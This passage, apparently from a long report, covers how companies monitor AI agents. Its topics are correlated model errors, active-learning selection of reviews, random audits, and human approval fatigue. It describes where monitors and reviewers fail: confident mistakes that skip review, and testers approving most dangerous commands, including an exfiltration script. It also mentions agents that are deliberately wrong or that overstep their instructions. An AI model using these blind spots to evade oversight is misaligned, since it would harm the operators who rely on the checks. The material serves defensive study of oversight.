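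A company could ask both models whether its rules allow a refund, then ask separately whether its rules forbid it. The method works only if exactly one of the two claims is true, so the company can use only cases that its rules settle.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the floor, or provable minimum, was 2% to 11%.

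A model can have a low error floor and still make many mistakes. If it always answers opposite questions consistently, its floor is zero no matter how many false claims it accepts. To estimate the errors that the floor misses, people have to label some of the actions that every agent accepted.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority's output. This makes the system very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, doubted that they would, because people working separately still tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

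Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once.

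Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

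Majority voting still helped a great deal. The researchers tested every possible team of three programs and found that a team's majority vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program.

Both findings hold because the programs failed in two different ways. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and on nearly all of them it was the only one that failed, so any two other programs would outvote it. The failures that voting did not remove came mostly from one shared mistake in geometry. Many programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs written in all three languages and with different tools failed on the same 419 inputs.

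The published totals fit if 18 of the 48 programs failed on those 419 inputs. In that case, the average of 387 failures per program consists of about 230 that were almost all unique to one program and 157 that many programs shared. Voting would have removed nearly all of the first group but reduced the second only to 131.

Calling a person whenever the three programs differ would do better than voting. If 18 of the 48 programs share the mistake, at least two members of a random team have it 31% of the time, which is enough to decide the vote. All three have it only 5% of the time. A person would have to settle about 1,000 of the million inputs, and about 20 failures would go unnoticed on average, compared with 131 after voting. These figures assume that the person is always right, and they are averages over all teams. A company that happened to choose three programs with the mistake would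 miss all 419 failures without any warning.

Some early systems used disagreement between programs as a reason to stop, so they didn't have to determine which program was right. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turned red when two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, the system that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected itself if its two programs differed by too much for too long, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely.

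A company can't show through testing alone that shared failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the failure rates life-critical software requires.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

Adding more agents helps less and less when their mistakes are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their mistakes, the effective number of independent votes is

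*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Kohli asked nine language models from seven developers to judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as right. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, votes.

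All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Disagreement could still have exposed some of those 51 items, because the judges had three possible answers and could be wrong in different ways. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. On the other 22 of the 51 items, the judges chose different wrong answers, which would have been a reason to ask a person to review them. Sending every split to a person would have caught about 90% of the majority's mistakes, but people would have had to review 68% of the items.

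These items were harder than usual because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree about, so some of the judges' "mistakes" are probably reasonable minority readings. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

People's mistakes seem less alike. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same three sets of sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since everyone who thinks an event is unlikely is wrong in the same direction if it happens. Even so, both results suggest that asking a person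 may add more information than asking another model.

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often every agent is wrong at once. Suppose three agents check 100 wrong actions, each accepts 10 of them, and any two agents have 2 of their mistakes in common. If all three share the same 2 mistakes, 2 wrong actions get through without any disagreement. If each pair shares a different 2, at least one agent rejects each wrong action. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

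Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that estimates based on pairwise correlations can understate how often models all fail together. On a set of maths problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2%, but a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it is based on just 17 problems. The result still gives a company reason to count directly how often all its agents accept a wrong action, rather than calculate it from pairs.

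### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, disagreement will become a weaker sign of error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random.

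On one set of questions, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of 5.5 percentage points in this agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. On a second set, sharing a developer or basic design mattered more than accuracy.

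Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. If their errors were independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

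Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise just because better models miss only hard questions. The study used multiple-choice questions and didn't establish what causes the trend.

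Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. The strongest models' failures were less like those of other models, apparently because the strongest models avoided simple errors that many weaker ones made.

The findings may be compatible, since Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones. A strong model can fail differently from a weak one and still resemble other strong models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The four most accurate models came from different developers, yet their answers were more like one another's than like those of weaker models. None of these studies tested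 today's best models, so it is uncertain how similar those models' mistakes are.

Two models can share fewer mistakes even as their mistakes become more correlated. Suppose both models' error rates fall from 10% to 2%, while the correlation between their mistakes rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Out of 100 wrong actions, the number that both accept falls from 3.7 to 1.0. The company is safer overall, even though disagreement now exposes only 49% of each model's mistakes, down from 63%.

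### Choosing models that fail differently

Majority voting helps more when the programs come from different models than when they all come from one. Nogueira and colleagues measured the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share was 27% for teams of three programs from the same model and 44% for teams that used different models. However, no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

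Knowing who developed each model doesn't help much in choosing which ones to combine. In Kohli's experiment, each of the three pairs with the most similar mistakes combined models from two different developers, and the closest pair was Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth.

It is better to test the candidates on past mistakes, by collecting known wrong actions and counting how many both models in each pair accept. A hundred examples would be enough to distinguish a pair that shares one mistake from a pair that shares twenty, but not two from three. The examples should include mistakes that customers or auditors found later, because any mistake found through disagreement between the agents is one they didn't all share.

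The form of the question also affects how many shared mistakes disagreement can reveal. When agents only say whether an action is acceptable, two agents that are both wrong about it always agree. When they propose their own actions, they can be wrong in different ways, as Kohli's judges were on 22 items. Asking only for verdicts causes fewer false alarms but misses these differences. But the advantage of open proposals can be small. On the Colombian law questions, which had four options each, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

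### Giving agents different evidence

Agents that reason perfectly will still share a mistake if they all rely on the same faulty information. If an order record doesn't show that a customer has already received a refund, five agents that read the record may all propose a second one. Replacing some of the agents with a different model wouldn't help, but having one agent check the payment provider's records could reveal the first refund.

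Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian law test show the same problem. Of the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly, two required a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models to know about. A vote among 15 models can't supply a missing document, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources, rather than from consensus.

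Research on people offers some support for this approach. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which averaging a person's repeated estimates helped more if the person reconsidered the question from a different premise. None of the experiments described here tested whether giving agents different evidence makes their mistakes less correlated, so the case for doing so rests mainly on the reasoning above.

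When agents that saw different records disagree, each may have reasoned correctly from what it saw. At least one answer is still wrong, but the error may be in a record, so a reviewer needs to see what each agent relied on.

### Changing the method

Rewording the instructions does little to make mistakes less alike. With two other prompts, Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.15 and 2.17 votes, almost the same as before. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the figure to 1.94. In the programming experiment, combining different prompts raised the share of the possible improvement achieved only from 41% to 44%, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Combining different programming languages raised it from 37% to 44%.

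Probes, which read a model's internal state instead of its written answer, reduce shared mistakes by being more accurate. In an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, replacing written answers with probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but the mistakes were still at least as correlated as before. The researchers also trained a detector specifically to find false claims that both probes had accepted, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets. More accurate probes of the same two models, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, reached 0.90 on the same task. A company that wants to find its agents' shared mistakes may therefore do best to use a more accurate checker.

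Changing the agents can't fix unclear instructions. Some of the coding agents' programs failed because the specification could be read in two ways. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that dealt with this by writing two separate specifications and comparing them before anyone wrote the programs. A company could have two people write the refund rules separately and resolve the differences before giving the rules to its agents.

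### Checks that don't use a model

Ordinary code can check some facts without sharing a language model's blind spots. It can reject a refund that exceeds the price paid, or one that would go to a customer who didn't place the order. Even a crude check can be valuable if its failures are independent of the model's. Suppose the company's main model accepts 5 of the 100 wrong actions. If a second model accepts 10, with a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 2.9. If a set of fixed rules accepts 50, but independently of the main model, the rules and the main model both accept 2.5.

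This advantage is easily lost, because simple rules tend to catch obvious mistakes that the model would have caught anyway. If the correlation between the rules and the model is 0.1, both miss 3.6 wrong actions, and the second model is the better choice. The most useful rules target mistakes that the company's agents have made together.

Such checks are also limited to what code can establish. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reviews evidence on which tools fix which kinds of error. In one case, handing the arithmetic to ordinary code raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining mistakes came from misunderstanding the problems. Running a program likewise helps to find syntax errors and references to things that don't exist, but not errors of logic. In the lamp example, code can confirm that the customer paid $40 and received a $15 discount, but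 not whether the lamp arrived broken.

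## Confident mistakes and the need for random checks

The company can write a rule against refunds that exceed the price paid, but it depends on its scores to catch mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

Suppose the agents also pay suppliers' invoices. In every wrong payment reviewers have labelled so far, the amount was wrong, so the scoring model has learned to predict errors from the amount. Then some suppliers start sending the same $100 invoice twice under different invoice numbers, and the agents pay both. The amounts are right, so the model gives each duplicate payment only a 1% chance of being wrong.

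None of the selection rules sends these payments to a person. Uncertainty sampling skips them because 1% is far from 50%. Committee members trained on the same labels have probably learned the same shortcut, so they agree on the wrong answer. A rule that compares expected loss with the cost of review also skips them, because the expected loss is $1 and a review costs $2. The agent has no reason to ask for help, since it believes it is following its instructions. Scores based on doubt also don't measure intent, so an agent that is deliberately and consistently wrong may not look uncertain.

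A few labels would probably be enough to teach the model about duplicates, because the earlier payments are in the company's records. But nobody provides those labels, as in Dasgupta's example of the overlooked refunds. The loop gets worse if the company counts every unreviewed action as acceptable when it retrains the model, because each unnoticed duplicate then becomes another example of an acceptable payment.

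### A model that learns from its own verdicts

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied a loop of this kind by training language models on maths problems without using the right answers. Each model attempted each problem eight times, and training rewarded the attempts that matched the most common answer. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the most common answer was right less and less often, because training reinforced the model's own mistakes. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the problems whose most common answer was wrong, so those wrong labels were the main cause.

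Wang and colleagues then supplied the right answers to 20% of the problems, using several methods to choose the problems. The table shows the average accuracy on six sets of maths problems for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Problems with right answers | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
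| 20%, highest entropy over the eight answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, lowest token probabilities | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| 20%, CARE (the researchers' method) | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing problems by the model's uncertainty was about as good as choosing them at random, and neither was much better than having no right answers. Suppose seven of the eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the eighth is right. The entropy is only 0.54 bits, compared with 1.56 bits for a 3–3–2 split, so selecting by entropy would choose the split problem first. But the first problem does more damage, because training rewards the seven wrong attempts and penalises the right one, the opposite of what it would do with the right label.

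CARE uses the labels collected so far to train a small classifier that predicts which of the most common answers are wrong. It requests labels for the problems where a wrong answer would distort training most. CARE discards the other doubtful problems, whereas the other methods in the table trained on them. This probably explains part of its advantage, since the simpler methods improved when they trained only on problems with right answers. The experiments covered only maths and logic puzzles, but they give a company good reason to leave unreviewed actions out of its training data instead of treating them as acceptable.

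### Paying people to find mistakes

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost call a model's high-confidence mistakes "unknown unknowns" and the cases where it is uncertain "known unknowns". They point out that uncertainty sampling and query by committee both select known unknowns, and so avoid the cases where unknown unknowns occur.

Random checks can find unknown unknowns, but slowly. Attenberg and colleagues worked with a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which made up less than 0.1% of all pages. If such a classifier correctly classifies 95% of the pages of each kind, a person has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hate-speech page that it missed.

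The researchers instead paid people online to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. In an earlier version, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The final version therefore had a separate task for each kind of mistake.

The hate-speech classifier made mistakes on 27% of the pages that people submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the mistakes that people found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless.

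Many of these mistakes also followed a pattern. A new model trained on some of the submitted mistakes could classify others correctly, but a model trained on mistakes from the comparison sample could not. The classifiers had apparently missed whole types of page, much as the scoring model misses duplicate invoices.

A company could pay its staff to work in a test copy of its systems and invent tasks that lead its agents to take wrong actions with low risk scores. An experienced accountant, for example, might well try a duplicate invoice. These tests can find kinds of mistakes but can't measure how common they are in ordinary work, because staff design the tasks to cause them.

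### Searching among the confident predictions

A company can also search its existing actions for unknown unknowns. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It can separate the dogs from the cats perfectly by colour, so it later confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

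Their method first sorts the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A person checks one item from each group. It then favours groups where checks have found many mistakes, but gives a bonus to groups with few checks so far. In an experiment with 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the method soon concentrated on groups such as white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and made fewer checks on white cats. It did better than checking at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the pictures least like the training data.

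The method depends on mistakes occurring in clusters. In three of their four datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the clusters themselves by removing certain kinds of example from the training data. They also checked 20% of the confident predictions. Checking that share would take the company more than nine days of reviews for each day of actions.

Suppose the scoring model flags 500 of the day's 10,000 actions. The other 9,500 include 40 mistakes, 30 of which are duplicates among 500 invoice payments. A reviewer checking random invoice payments would find a duplicate after about 17 checks on average, but one checking random unflagged actions would need about 240 to find any mistake. The company doesn't know in advance that invoices are the problem, so it has to spread its checks over many groups until it finds the first duplicate, and clustering helps mainly after that.

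### Why selected labels give the wrong error rate

The same day's actions show why a company can't read its error rate directly from its review labels. Of the flagged actions, 60 out of 500 are wrong, and 40 unflagged actions are also wrong. That makes 100 wrong actions in all, a true error rate of 1%. Reviewers check 150 random flagged actions and 50 random unflagged ones. On average, they find 18 wrong actions in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The error rate among the 200 labels is therefore about 9%, nine times the true rate.

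The figure is also unreliable for comparing months. If the company switches to 100 reviews from each group, the apparent rate falls to about 6%, even though the agents haven't improved.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found the same kind of overestimate in experiments with image classifiers. The labelled images were harder than average because the selection rule favoured hard ones.

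### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

The company can correct the estimate by making each reviewed action stand for the right number of actions. A flagged action has a 150 in 500 chance of review, so each reviewed one stands for 500/150 ≈ 3.3 actions. An unflagged action has a 50 in 9,500 chance, so each reviewed one stands for 190. The average estimate is then

(18 × 3.33 + 0.21 × 190)/10,000 = (60 + 40)/10,000 = 1%.

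However, no single day gives an estimate close to 1%. On about 81% of days, reviewers find no wrong action among the 50 unflagged ones, and the estimate is about 0.6%. On about 17% of days they find one, which adds 190 wrong actions to the estimated total and raises the estimate to 2.5%. The company therefore has to combine results from many days to get a useful estimate.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built this correction into the active-learning loop. When item *t* arrives, their algorithm requests its label with probability *p*ₜ. If *Q*ₜ is 1 when it requests the label and 0 otherwise, the estimated average loss over *T* items is

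(1/*T*) Σ (*Q*ₜ/*p*ₜ) × lossₜ.

An item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times if the algorithm selects it and not at all if it doesn't, so on average it counts once. In one version, a committee of ten decision trees sets the selection probability *p*ₜ, which rises with the largest disagreement between any two trees but never falls below 10%. This amounts to query by committee with permanent random checks. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, it performed as well as training on every label while using about 66% of them. On five other datasets, it used between 40% and 82% of the labels, with similar or better accuracy in most cases.

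A 10% minimum would require about 1,000 reviews a day in the running example, five times the budget. The minimum can be lower, but it can't be zero. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, the correction is exact because the algorithm sets the selection probabilities, so they are known. If reviewers take only the 200 highest-scoring actions, the others have no chance of selection, and weighting can't replace their missing labels. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate is then too low by exactly the excluded items' contribution to the error. If reviewers never check unflagged actions, even the weighted estimate stays near 0.6% indefinitely.

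Farquhar and colleagues suggest an easy way to adapt any selection rule. With a small probability, the system picks an item at random, and otherwise it follows the usual rule. They also derive weights for choosing items one at a time without repeats. If the pool has *N* items, the company will label *M* of them, and the *m*th item had probability *q* of being picked at that step, its weight is

1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

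If every remaining action is equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. For the first of 200 picks from 10,000 actions, an action with ten times the average chance gets a weight of about 0.12, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets 9.8.

These weights are more useful for measuring a model than for training it. In the experiments, they improved a simple linear model but made neural networks slightly worse or left them about the same. Neural networks tend to fit their training examples too closely, which makes their training error look too low. Selecting hard examples makes it look too high, so the two biases partly cancel. The company can therefore use the weights to calculate its error rate but train its scoring model without them.

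### Dividing the reviews between catching and measuring

The 150 reviews of flagged actions catch most of the mistakes, while the other 50 mainly measure what the scores miss. The table compares four ways to divide the day's 200 reviews. The typical error is the root-mean-square error of the estimated rate, in percentage points, assuming every day has the same numbers of wrong actions.

| Flagged actions reviewed | Unflagged actions reviewed | Wrong actions found per day | Typical error, one day | Typical error, 20 days combined |
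|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 24 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 50 | 18 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 42 | 158 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 190 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The last row shows roughly what 200 completely random checks would give. They measure the error rate better than the 150–50 split but catch only two wrong actions a day. Reviewing only flagged actions catches the most. Its estimate is also the closest over a single day, but only because the unflagged actions happen to contain just 40 mistakes. If they contained 400, the estimate would still be 0.6% while the true rate would be 4.6%, and the company couldn't detect the difference from its labels.

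The third row is the best split for measurement alone. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows that an item's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it. Flagged actions are 28 times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, so they should be only about five times (the square root of 28) as likely to be reviewed. The 150–50 split makes them 57 times as likely.

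A company that mainly wants to stop mistakes might still choose 150 and 50, and wait a few weeks for a good estimate. It can't calculate the best split for measurement without a rough estimate of the error rate among unflagged actions, and it needs random checks to get that estimate.

### When the model is too sure of itself

Zrnic and Candès also use the model's predictions to make the estimate more precise. Their method starts with a prediction for every item and uses the labels only to correct it:

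estimated average = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*X*ᵢ) + (*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(*X*ᵢ)].

Here *f*(*X*ᵢ) is the prediction for item *i*, *Y*ᵢ is its true label, π(*X*ᵢ) is the chance that it is selected for labeling, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person labels it and 0 otherwise. When the predictions are good, there is little to correct. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method at best needed over 80% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling to reach the same precision.

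The saving would be much smaller for confident mistakes, because predictions help only if they distinguish some unflagged actions from others. Suppose the scoring model gives all 9,500 unflagged actions a 1% chance of being wrong. The predictions add 95 wrong actions to the total, and the corrections from 50 random checks subtract the same 95, so the result is the same as without the model.

Overconfidence can also make a weighted estimate very erratic. Suppose a company spreads its 200 reviews over 10,000 actions in proportion to the model's uncertainty. An action with a hundredth of the average uncertainty has a 0.02% chance of selection, so its weight is 5,000. If a reviewer checks it and finds it wrong, this one label adds 50 percentage points to the day's estimated error rate. Zrnic and Candès prevent this by mixing in random selection. If half the reviews are assigned at random, every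 action has at least a 1% chance of selection, and no weight exceeds 100.

Two later papers try to choose the mixture of random and uncertainty-based selection more carefully. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn that poor uncertainty scores can make active selection less precise than random selection. Their method adjusts the share of random selection to the quality of the scores so that it never does worse than random selection. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn a smooth relationship between uncertainty and the chance of selection, which makes their method less sensitive to noise in the scores.

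It can also help to let a different model choose which examples to label. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) selected test images to estimate how well an image classifier worked. For one neural network trained on only 250 images, selecting by the network's own entropy gave a less precise estimate than random selection. Selecting with a random forest, a simpler type of model, gave the best estimate of all the methods they tried. The forest didn't need to be more accurate than the network, because its mistakes were different enough to reveal the network's.

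In larger tests, Kossen and colleagues used a committee of networks to choose the images. Entropy had underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, and the committee identified most of these mistakes. This method needed between a quarter and half as many labels as random selection to reach the same precision. They gave every image a minimum chance of selection because a committee can also be confidently wrong.

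The best score for choosing training examples can be a poor one for choosing test examples. Mutual information, which ignores uncertainty that more labels can't remove, did worse than plain entropy at choosing test images. Labelling an action that reviewers find hard to judge may not improve the scoring model, but the action still counts towards the error rate.

### What a run of clean checks proves

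On most days, reviewers find nothing wrong among the 50 unflagged actions. How reassuring this is depends on how often it would happen if the error rate were high. If a share *p* of the actions is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If *n* random checks find no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to the unflagged actions.

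| Random checks without a mistake | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong actions this allows among 9,500 | Days needed at 50 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 570 | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 95 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 600 |

One clean day therefore proves very little, because the labels that give a weighted estimate of 0.6% are also compatible with a true rate of about 6%. If 40 of the 9,500 actions were wrong, reviewers would find about four mistakes on average in 1,000 checks and would be unlikely to find none. Even one mistake in *n* checks raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*.

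The rule applies only to random checks, so the company can't count reviews of actions that it selected by score. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong action and that the error rate stays the same. After a major update to the agents, the company has to start counting again.

### Rare actions that do great harm

Random checks can't rule out the rarest mistakes. Suppose one action in a million permanently deletes data worth $1 million. The company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, so this happens about once every 100 days and costs an average of $10,000 a day. The 100 ordinary mistakes a day, at $50 each, cost half as much.

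To show that the rate of such deletions is below one in a million, reviewers would need about 3 million random checks without finding one. This would take the whole review budget for 41 years, during which the agents would make about 150 of these deletions. Random checks are also unlikely to stop any particular deletion, since 50 checks among 9,500 unflagged actions have about a 0.5% chance of including it.

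For these actions, the company should select based on how much harm an action could do, no matter how confident the scoring model is. It can block permanent deletions with ordinary code, or require a person to approve every irreversible action, which would take about 80 reviews a day at the rate Anthropic estimated. Paying staff to try to cause such a deletion in a test copy would also find weaknesses much sooner than random checks would.

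These measures work only if the company knows which actions are irreversible. Random checks can help test this if reviewers also record whether they could have undone each action that the system treated as reversible. If 1,000 random checks of these actions find no irreversible ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of them are irreversible. That could still be almost 30 a day, so the company also needs backups that its agents can't delete.

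## What the human reviewer catches, misses and costs

The best evidence suggests that people who approve an agent's commands often don't recognise a wrong action when they see it, although most of the calculations so far assume that they do.

### One dangerous command among many requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study. They used the coding agent in a test environment, where it asked permission before running commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the request.

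The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a classifier that checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, a pattern known as approval fatigue. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

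In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer in the running example would approve 99% of randomly chosen actions. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

Anthropic sells the agent and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. An earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary work but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Willison (2026) accepts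 that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The experiment is strong evidence against asking people to approve every action. It didn't test a short queue of selected actions, where reviewers would see fewer of them and a larger share would be wrong.

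### What a shorter queue might change

If 60 of 500 flagged actions are wrong, a reviewer sees a wrong one about once every eight reviews, rather than once every hundred. People may stay more alert when mistakes are this common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, and the average player missed a third of those, compared with 86% in Anthropic's experiment. But the players had chosen to play and knew threats were coming, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the higher share of dangerous commands.

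The players also blocked many harmless commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The threat they missed most often was a harmless-sounding command that ran a script sending data to an outside server. Players approved it 65% of the time, although the log just above the request showed what the script did.

Poor approval requests cause damage in real use too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information for a sensible decision (some cases involved both). Users can judge a request worded "this will delete 340 files" more easily than the command that would delete them.

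Even a queue of selected actions can be too long. The company has 200 reviews a day, four times the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers were stopping only 5% of dangerous commands. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. If the decline starts after 50 reviews, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions by the 75th. When this reviewer was sent 72% of the 125 test actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer was sent all of them. This result depends on the assumed rate of decline, which Turan didn't measure in people.

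Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to take this decline into account. It learns when to save a person's attention, because reviewing many cases eventually makes that person less reliable. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, but the fatigue was again simulated, with reviewers who improve at first and then tire. Wauters saw a similar pattern in the game, though players may also have rushed as time ran out. The company could divide its 200 reviews among four people and avoid leaving the most dangerous actions until the end of a shift.

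### Mistakes that people miss when they are trying to find them

Some wrong actions are hard to recognise even when the reviewer has time to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

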